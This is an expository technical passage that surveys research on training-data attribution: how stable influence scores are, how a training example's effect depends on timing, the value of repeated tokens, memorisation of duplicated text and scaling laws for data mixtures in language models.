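In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), K and Søgaard measured how much influence scores depend on the order of the training data. They trained small image classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 examples, and handwritten As from Bs, using about 800. They changed only the order of the data between runs, keeping the initial parameters fixed, and compared the scores from each pair of runs. The last two columns of the table show the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings, which would be about 10% by chance.

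| Method | Correlation, digits | Correlation, letters | Overlap, digits | Overlap, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.112 | 0.004 | 17% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 0.071 | 0.005 | 33% | 32% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.354 | 0.210 | 19% | 22% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.849 | 0.826 | 79% | 70% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.976 | 0.931 | 71% | 50% |

Even exact retraining gave almost unrelated influence scores for two orders of the training examples. K and Søgaard concluded that exact retraining is not a gold standard for neural networks, and that an example's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other examples. They recommended averaging scores over several models, which made the scores much more stable.

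A stable method can still be inaccurate. Cosine similarity was among the most stable methods in the table but also among the worst at finding training examples that an attacker had planted. TracIn with every step varies more than the checkpoint version partly because it records a real difference between runs, namely which of two similar examples came first and got most of the credit.

### Order effects and noise

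Random variation between runs could explain the low correlations for retraining. The classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate, so removing one example out of about a thousand probably changed very little on average, and small random differences between runs could easily hide such a change. The same objection applies to any claimed interaction, because retraining with a new random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, changes the test loss even if the training set stays the same.

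Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond by defining effects over many runs. Training on a dataset produces a probability distribution over models, and the effect of an example is the difference between the distributions with and without it. One can measure this difference by comparing their means or variances, or by computing the Wasserstein distance between them, which is how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

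In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the predicted and actual effects of leaving out one example had a correlation near zero for single runs. When the results were averaged over hundreds of seeds for each left-out example, the correlation approached 0.9. Single-example effects are therefore predictable in this setting, but one run is far too noisy to show them.

The choice of comparison affects which examples seem important. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data by how much removing them changed the distribution of results. The top tenths of the rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% for the concrete data and 54% for handwritten digits. For the rankings by mean and by variance, the overlap was only 8% and 11%, about the level expected by chance. *f-INE* (2025) illustrates the difference with two examples.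 Removing the first always changes accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second changes it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but the first example matters more to someone who trains once, and the second may matter more to someone who trains many models and keeps the best.

Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a single effect. If test losses have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and each of the four training sets has n runs, the standard error of the additive contrast is 2σ/√n. With σ = 0.02 and a true contrast of 0.01, it takes 64 runs per training set, or 256 in total, to make the contrast twice its standard error. A single effect of the same size takes only 64 runs in total. Interactions are often smaller than the effects of the individual examples, which further increases the number of runs required.

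Averaging over seeds also affects the choice between additive and multiplicative influence. The additive contrast of the average losses equals the average of the additive contrasts for individual seeds, but this is not true of the ratio contrast. Suppose training on neither example, A alone, B alone and both gives losses of 8, 4, 4 and 2 for half of the seeds, and 2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.02 for the other half. The effects multiply exactly for every seed, so each seed's ratio contrast is 1, but the average losses of 5, 2.1, 2.1 and 1.01 have a ratio contrast of about 1.15. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting the floor from each loss and averaging the logarithms of the results.

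Training with and without an example on the same seed can remove much of the noise, but the result then applies only to that seed. This is a drawback for someone choosing data for future models, who needs the average over seeds, but not for someone investigating an existing model, who wants to know what happened in the run that produced it.

### Dividing up the credit for each step

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) computes Shapley values for a single run by treating each step as a separate game, rather than retraining on subsets of the data. The players are the examples in the batch, and the payoff of a subset is how much the test loss would have changed if the step had used only that subset. An example's score for the run is the sum of its values over all steps.

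If the test loss is replaced by its tangent, each example's value is its first-order TracIn score for that step, with the sign reversed. The second-order version adds

(η²/2) g_zᵀ H_test Σ g_j,

where g_z is the gradient on the example, H_test is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss, and the sum runs over the whole batch. The term splits the interaction between each pair of examples equally between them. Since a negative value means a drop in loss, a positive term reduces an example's credit, as happens when the batch contains similar examples.

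Suppose a batch contains two copies of the test example, the residual is 10, and each copy alone would reduce it to 7.5. Together they reduce it to 5, which lowers the loss from 50 to 12.5, a drop of 37.5. The first-order version assigns each copy a drop of 25, for a total of 50. The second-order term removes 6.25 from each, which makes the total exactly 37.5.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions by training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large collection of text. In one test, they rewrote a training text and checked how highly each method ranked the original among about 320,000 training texts. In another, they removed all texts with harmful scores, trained again, and counted the steps needed to reach a given test loss.

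| Measure | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted loss change for one step | under 10% | under 4% |
| Rank of the original, for a heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Rank of the original, for a new text on a similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 |
| Reduction in training steps after removing harmful texts | about 25% | about 25% |
| Training time compared with normal | about the same | about twice as long |

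The interaction term made the accounting for each step more accurate but hardly changed the practical results. Interactions between training examples could still be important, because the term covers only examples in the same batch. In a run of T steps that uses each example once, only about one in T pairs of examples shares a batch, and a random batch from such a large collection will rarely contain near-duplicates.

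Neither version captures interactions between steps. Both compute each step's payoff from the parameters that the actual run had reached, even for a subset that leaves out an example used earlier in the run. As with TracIn, the scores may therefore not predict the result of training without the example.

For a mathematical test text, general web pages helped during the first few steps of training, but their contribution soon became negative and then approached zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text helps at first because it teaches grammar and common knowledge. Scientific papers from arXiv contributed far more than their share of the data would predict.

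### Removing an example from one step

The method of Wang, Song and colleagues follows an example's effect through the rest of the run. They ask what would happen to the final test loss if an example were missing from the one step that used it, with everything else in the run unchanged. Like the unrolled differentiation of Hara and colleagues, their estimate multiplies the missing step by the matrices of all later steps. They make this affordable by approximating each Hessian with products of the gradients in that batch. The estimated effect of example z on the final parameters is then a vector

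v(z) = η [g_z − Σ (g_z′ · g_z) v(z′)],

where the sum runs over all examples z′ in later steps. The dot product of v(z) with the final test gradient estimates how much the test loss would rise without z.

In the formula, later data can make an early example redundant because each later example subtracts from v(z) in proportion to how closely its gradient matches that of z. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing, whose effect shrinks if many later documents cover the same subject but persists if few do. This effect depends on the content of the later examples, unlike the general fading of early examples, which could affect all data equally.

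On handwritten digits, the estimates had a high rank correlation with retraining results, both when an example was removed from the last of three epochs and when it was removed from all three. Influence functions gave the same scores in both cases, and those scores correlated only weakly with the retraining results. To estimate the effect of removing an example from all epochs, the method adds up the example's vectors from each epoch. Like SOURCE, it would have to estimate the effect of a group by adding up the estimates for individual examples, so it has the same weakness with redundant documents.

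When Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, was trained on 1% of the Pile, batches from a brief period at the start had a large average influence on the final model. Batches from a much longer period after that had little, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. These figures are adjusted for the learning rate, so its schedule alone doesn't explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to large gradients at the start of training, and the later rise to the smaller amount of similar data that follows later batches.

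They then trained models with a method that picks examples whose gradients match those of a validation set. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as using it throughout, so selecting data in the middle added little. Using it only in those first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the improvement. The estimates assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step.

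Timing can determine whether a copy of the test text ranks as the most important training example. After GPT-2 had trained for one epoch on Wikipedia articles, the highest-scoring example for a passage about a military video game was a text about the history of war. The training set contained an exact copy of the passage, but it ranked first only after the second epoch.

### Examples that help early and harm later

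In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the same example changes from helpful to harmful. They trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of eight living things. Such a network learns broad distinctions first, such as animals versus plants, then mammals versus birds, and finally dogs versus cats.

One experiment tested the effect of timing by removing the dog example for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 epochs. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. Dogs and cats share most of their features, so training on the dog helps the network learn about the cat while it is learning what they have in common, but hurts when it has to learn how they differ. For the sparrow, which is less similar to the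 dog, the critical period came earlier.

Neither additive nor multiplicative influence can produce such a reversal. The combined equation of Guu and colleagues can, but it would predict that the harm keeps growing as the loss falls further below the example's floor. In the experiment, the harm instead peaked around epoch 6,000.

Lee and colleagues also estimated influence without retraining. They randomly perturbed the parameters around a checkpoint many times and measured the covariance of the losses on two examples. If the losses tend to fall together, training on one example should help with the other. Near a transition, the perturbed models may split into two groups that have learned different solutions. If their shares are π and 1 − π, the split adds

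π(1 − π) dᵢ dⱼ

to the covariance, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences between the groups' average losses on the two examples. This term is largest when the groups are equal in size, and it is negative if the new solution improves one example and worsens the other. That would explain why influence can peak or change sign when a model learns something new.

In the linear network, these estimates followed a pattern similar to the retraining results, although Lee and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best match. The brief removals are stronger evidence because they measured the change of sign directly.

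The same method suggests that influence also changes sign in language models. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but the effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than in the linear network because it comes from covariances.

Methods that add up an example's effects over a whole run can hide such reversals. If training on the dog lowers the loss on the cat by 2 at one stage and raises it by 2 at another, the TracIn score for the whole run is zero. That may be a fair summary of the total effect, but it makes the dog look irrelevant even though it changed the loss on the cat at both stages.

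Timing also mattered when Lee and colleagues gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns. Language models learn to form components called induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Adding the extra weight as these heads began to form sped up their formation much more than adding it earlier.

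## Repeated data and mixtures of sources: evidence from whole datasets

Retraining a large language model with and without each of many documents is too expensive. But developers train models on different amounts of text, for different numbers of epochs and with different shares of each source, and then fit formulas to the losses. These formulas depend on counts of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, so they describe the effects of individual examples only on average.

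Such an average still contains some information about interactions. Suppose the loss above its floor falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of equally large random blocks of text, and is 8 with one block. It is then 5.66 with two blocks and 4.62 with three. If the effects of the second and third blocks were additive, it would be 3.31 with three blocks, and if they were multiplicative, it would be 4.00. The blocks are therefore more redundant than they would be if their effects were multiplicative.

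But the curve doesn't show which examples are redundant. A dataset in which every document overlaps a little with every other can produce the same curve as one with many near-copies and a few complementary pairs, like the documents about Paris and France.

### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with fresh text. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 epochs. For each repeated run, they estimated how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss in a single epoch. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the total including repeats and U_eq the fresh equivalent, the average value of a repeated token is

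η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so the second epoch lowered the loss about as much as an equal amount of new text would have. This reduction need not match the first epoch's, because new text also helps less the more a model has already read. At this stage, an exact copy of the dataset is hardly more redundant than fresh text from the same source.

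With more epochs, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, reaching one half after about

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where N is the number of parameters. That is four or five epochs for up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten for 300.

These measurements revise an influential formula from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value with each repetition. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes this as a geometric sum, in which each epoch contributes 1 − δ times as much effective data as the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues approximate the sum by

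D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−r/R*)),

where r is the number of epochs after the first and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. Four epochs then count as 3.7 epochs of fresh data, 16 epochs count as 10.5, and no amount of repetition counts as more than 16. The decay is multiplicative, but the quantity that shrinks by a fixed factor is the effective data from each epoch, not the loss.

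The formula matched their finding that repeating data for a few epochs raises the loss only slightly compared with using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than after one epoch on 178 billion. But for longer runs, the formula gives repetition more value than the newer measurements do, since it implies that the average value of repeated tokens falls to one half only after about 25 epochs. The two figures are not strictly comparable. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters beyond what the unique data can support, which accounts for part of the harm from repetition. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, makes repetition less harmful, and Chai and Xiong trained without it.

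*InfoLaw* (2026) also drops the constant rate of decay. In its formula, the rate depends on model size and falls as the total number of training tokens grows, which matches the direction of the trend in R_c.

### When another epoch does harm

Under the 2023 formula, repeating data can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. The formula underestimated the final loss of runs whose loss rose midway through training, such as those with 44 epochs. In Chai and Xiong's newer experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than the single-epoch run.

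They therefore added a separate cost that depends on

z = (R − 1) · N_total / U,

where R is the number of epochs and N_total counts all parameters. A formula with this cost fitted their 175 runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for one based on effective data. They credit *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) with an earlier version of the same term.

Because z increases with model size, larger models can train for fewer epochs on the same text before their loss starts to rise. With one billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. An extra epoch therefore lowers the loss at first and raises it later, which neither additive nor multiplicative influence can represent. However, each run had its own learning rate schedule, so an eight-epoch run is not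 simply a four-epoch run continued for four more epochs.

Models that read each token the same number of times can still end up with different losses. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

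Another experiment kept the numbers of unique tokens and extra exposures the same but distributed the repeats differently. The model saw each repeated token twice in one version, and a third as many repeated tokens four times each in the other. If every extra exposure had the same value, the losses would be equal, but concentrating the repeats raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte. This small effect is closer to evidence about individual examples than the epoch counts are.

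Part of the problem is that the copies are identical. Chai and Xiong also split the same text into different tokens each time the model read it. This raised the loss by 0.010 after four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 after sixteen.

### Copies and how often a model reproduces them

All of these results concern the loss on new text. Other research measures how often a model reproduces the repeated text itself. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages of at least 50 tokens that a language model called Comma had copied from its training data when generating text without a prompt. The first 50 tokens of a copied passage occurred a median of 25 times in the training data, and in 18% of cases they occurred only once. Because the 18% is a share of the copied output, the chance of reproducing any given unique passage can still be tiny if unique passages vastly outnumber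 repeated ones in the training data.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, instead measured how often models reproduced each training sequence. They generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted the sequences that also appeared in the training data. On average, models produced a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy.

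This is compatible with diminishing returns in the loss. A language model generates a given sequence with probability e^(−S), where S is the sum of its losses on the tokens, in natural-log units. Suppose S = 30 − 3 ln(c) for a sequence with c copies.

| Copies | Total loss on the sequence | Drop in loss from the last copy | Frequency relative to one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 27.9 | 2.1 | 8 |
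| 3 | 26.7 | 1.2 | 27 |
| 10 | 23.1 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

The third copy lowers the loss by less than the second does, but it raises the relative frequency by 19, compared with 7 for the second. The copies are therefore redundant on the loss scale but complementary on the frequency scale. If the sequence has 25 tokens, the entire thousandfold increase requires the loss to fall by less than 0.3 per token.

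More generally, if S falls by k · ln(c), the frequency is proportional to c^k. When k is greater than 1, the frequency grows more than proportionally to c, even though each copy lowers the loss by less than the one before. This growth must eventually slow because a probability cannot exceed 1. The models were still far from that point, and produced sequences much less often than a model that had memorised its training data perfectly would.

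The factor of 1,000 probably overstates the effect of the copies themselves, because Kandpal and colleagues compared different texts. A legal notice that appears on ten websites may be easier to predict than a paragraph that appears on one. If the frequency follows a power law, a factor of 1,000 for ten copies means a factor of 8 for every doubling. But when they trained a model for twice as many epochs, which doubles the exposures to each text, the frequency only tripled, whatever the number of copies. Doubling the epochs also repeats all the other text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copies either. They also found that a model trained on data without exact duplicates reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as a model trained on data with them.

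More recent work does not always find the same curve. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so each additional copy adds less. But it measures how much of a passage a model recalls verbatim, a score that has a maximum, rather than how often the model produces the passage.

The training objective also affects whether models memorise repeated text. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither its 8-billion-parameter model nor its 70-billion-parameter one memorised book passages verbatim, although the passages were inserted into the training data up to 128 times. Both models were trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training loss and so makes it harder to learn an unbroken sequence.

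### The value of one example as the dataset grows

*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) proves that the usual formulas relating loss to dataset size are submodular, which means that an example never helps more when added to a dataset than when added to a subset of it. This rules out complementarity. However, the formulas depend only on the amount of data, so they treat all examples as interchangeable.

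Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, gave each example its own curve. They took random datasets of size k, trained models with and without example z, and averaged the drop in test loss from adding it. For most examples, the average closely followed

ψ_k(z) ≈ c(z) / k^α(z).

The constants c and α differ between examples, and c is negative for harmful ones. The formula explained 93% to 99% of the variance in these averages across three datasets and three kinds of model (logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks).

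The exponent α was most often between 1 and 1.5. If two examples are equally valuable in a dataset of 100 but have exponents of 1 and 1.5, the first is about three times as valuable as the second in a dataset of 1,000. In logistic regression, examples near the boundary between the classes tended to have lower exponents and so kept more of their value as the dataset grew.

Neither additive nor multiplicative influence fits this pattern. Under additive influence, an example would have the same value at every k. Under multiplicative influence, it would remove a constant fraction of the loss above the floor. But if that loss falls as 1/k^λ, the value of an average example falls as 1/k^(λ+1), so the fraction it removes is about λ/k, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Multiplicative influence also implies that two examples keep the same relative value at every dataset size, apart from a small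 correction for their own absence, but many of the fitted curves cross.

Covert and colleagues tested whether these crossings matter by choosing 20 examples to add to an existing dataset. The table shows the average gain in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, over 1,000 repetitions.

| How they chose the 20 examples | Added to 100 examples | Added to 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted value at 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 |
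| Highest predicted value at 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 |
| At random | 2.01 | 0.04 |

The best examples for the small dataset were almost no better than random ones for the large dataset, and vice versa. The results for film reviews were similar. On the third dataset, however, choosing examples by their value at 100 was barely better than choosing at random, even for the small dataset.

The curves average over random datasets, so they don't show which other examples make z more or less useful. Covert and colleagues often found that the same example helped in some datasets and hurt in others of the same size. They also warn that several highly ranked examples might be redundant with one another. They used simple models and small datasets, and left large neural networks to future work.

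### Mixtures of sources

Developers of language models also must decide what share of the training data should come from each source, such as websites, books and code. In the newest result, *LinMix* (2026) fits a linear regression to the results of small training runs and uses it to choose a mixture for a model with one billion parameters. With 24 sources, the chosen mixtures were as good as or better than those from nonlinear methods, and with 288 sources they were significantly better. This may favour additive effects, but the method also chose its small training runs differently from the nonlinear methods, so the form of the regression may not explain the whole difference.

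One of the main nonlinear formulas comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. If r_j is the share of source j, the loss on evaluation domain i is

L_i = c_i + k_i · exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this equals

L_i = c_i + k_i · e^(t_i1 r_1) · e^(t_i2 r_2) · …

Each source multiplies the loss above the floor c_i by its own factor. For instance, a source with t = −2 and a share of 30% contributes a factor of e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

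For a single evaluation domain, a linear formula can rank mixtures in the same order as this law, so its success in choosing good mixtures is weak evidence that the effects of sources add.

Ye and colleagues compared four formulas on mixtures of GitHub code, books and web pages. They fitted each formula to 24 mixtures and tested it on 8 others. The table shows each formula's average absolute error in predicting the test mixtures' losses.

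| Loss above the floor | Coefficients | Code | Books | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, each with its own weight | 7 | 0.0312 | 0.0121 | 0.0050 |
| Sum of exponentials with one shared weight | 5 | 0.3327 | 0.0119 | 0.0083 |
| Exponential of a product | 5 | 0.2177 | 0.0465 | 0.0947 |
| Exponential of a weighted sum | 5 | 0.0365 | 0.0074 | 0.0078 |

The formula in the last row, which multiplies the sources' factors, was about as accurate as the one in the first row, which adds a separate term for each source. The researchers chose the multiplicative formula because it has fewer coefficients. The experiment therefore supports multiplication as a compact description but doesn't show that it is more accurate than addition. A mixture chosen with the formula let a one-billion-parameter model match the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the training steps.

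### Shares must sum to one

In a mixture of fixed total size, adding code means removing something else, so a mixing law can't separate the benefit of adding code from the effect of removing other data. Suppose the coefficient t is −3 for code and −1 for web pages, so both seem to lower the loss. Adding 3 to both coefficients and multiplying k by e^(−3) leaves every prediction unchanged, because the shares sum to one. With the new coefficients of 0 and 2, code seems to have no effect and web pages seem harmful. Only the differences between coefficients affect the predictions, so a negative coefficient doesn't show that a source helps, although Ye and colleagues interpret it that way. Moving 10% of the mixture from web pages to code multiplies the loss above the floor by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, under either set of coefficients.

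The constraint also complicates the four-way comparison of neither, A, B and both. Suppose the baseline is all web pages, and the other mixtures replace a quarter of them with code, a quarter with books, or a quarter with code and another quarter with books. The web share is then 100%, 75%, 75% and 50%. Even if the loss is a sum of exponentials, one for each source's share, the additive contrast is generally not zero, because both replacements reduce the web share and the loss is curved in that share. An apparent interaction between code and books can therefore come entirely from the web pages they displace.

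Ye and colleagues' formula cannot represent complementary sources. For a single evaluation domain, the exponent is a weighted average of the coefficients, so the best mixture is always a single source. A balanced mixture can be best only when the evaluation combines several domains.

### Alternatives to the product

Later comparisons differ on how well the product formula fits. *Olmix* (2026) found that, with at least 75 training runs, a version of it fitted better than boosted trees, a sum of power laws and other alternatives. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) used 64 existing one-billion-parameter models, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources, and measured the error on mixtures left out of the fit.

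| Formula | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Product of one factor per source | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| "Additive" law | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Dai and Zheng | 1.53% | 0.034 |

The product formula is much worse than the "additive" law in relative error but only slightly worse in absolute error, so its largest relative errors are probably on sources where the loss is low.

The "additive" law comes from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), and its name is misleading here. At a fixed model size and amount of data, it has the form

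L_i = E_i + 1 / (Σ_j C_ij h_j^γ_ij),

where h_j is the share of source j. The contributions add up in the denominator, so the sources' effects on the loss do not add. If the contributions are positive and one could vary them independently, two sources would be more redundant than under multiplication. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that the additive version assumes the ranking of mixtures stays the same at every scale.

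Dai and Zheng derive their own formula from a theory in which a model has room for a limited number of skills. The model learns the same basic skills from every source, but it also learns specialised skills from each one. When code makes up a larger share of the data, its specialised skills matter more in training, so the model devotes more capacity to them and less to the specialised skills in books. Two sources can therefore interact even when their specialised content doesn't overlap. A second term in the formula depends only on how much data the model sees from the source in question. With three to five coefficients per source, their formula fitted the losses better than the product formula did with 19.

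If capacity causes part of the interaction, coefficients from small models may not apply to large ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that the formula of Ye and colleagues needs an additional term to extrapolate to larger models. The effects may also change during training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aioli* that several methods for choosing mixtures implicitly assume mixing laws, often with inaccurate coefficients. Their method re-estimates the coefficients throughout training.

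*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) adds a term for each pair of sources, and the term is zero if either source is absent. Like a product term in a datamodel, it can represent complementarity. But the coefficients come from existing open-weight models, whose developers may also have differed in many other choices. An apparent synergy between two sources could therefore partly reflect other choices made by developers who tend to use both.
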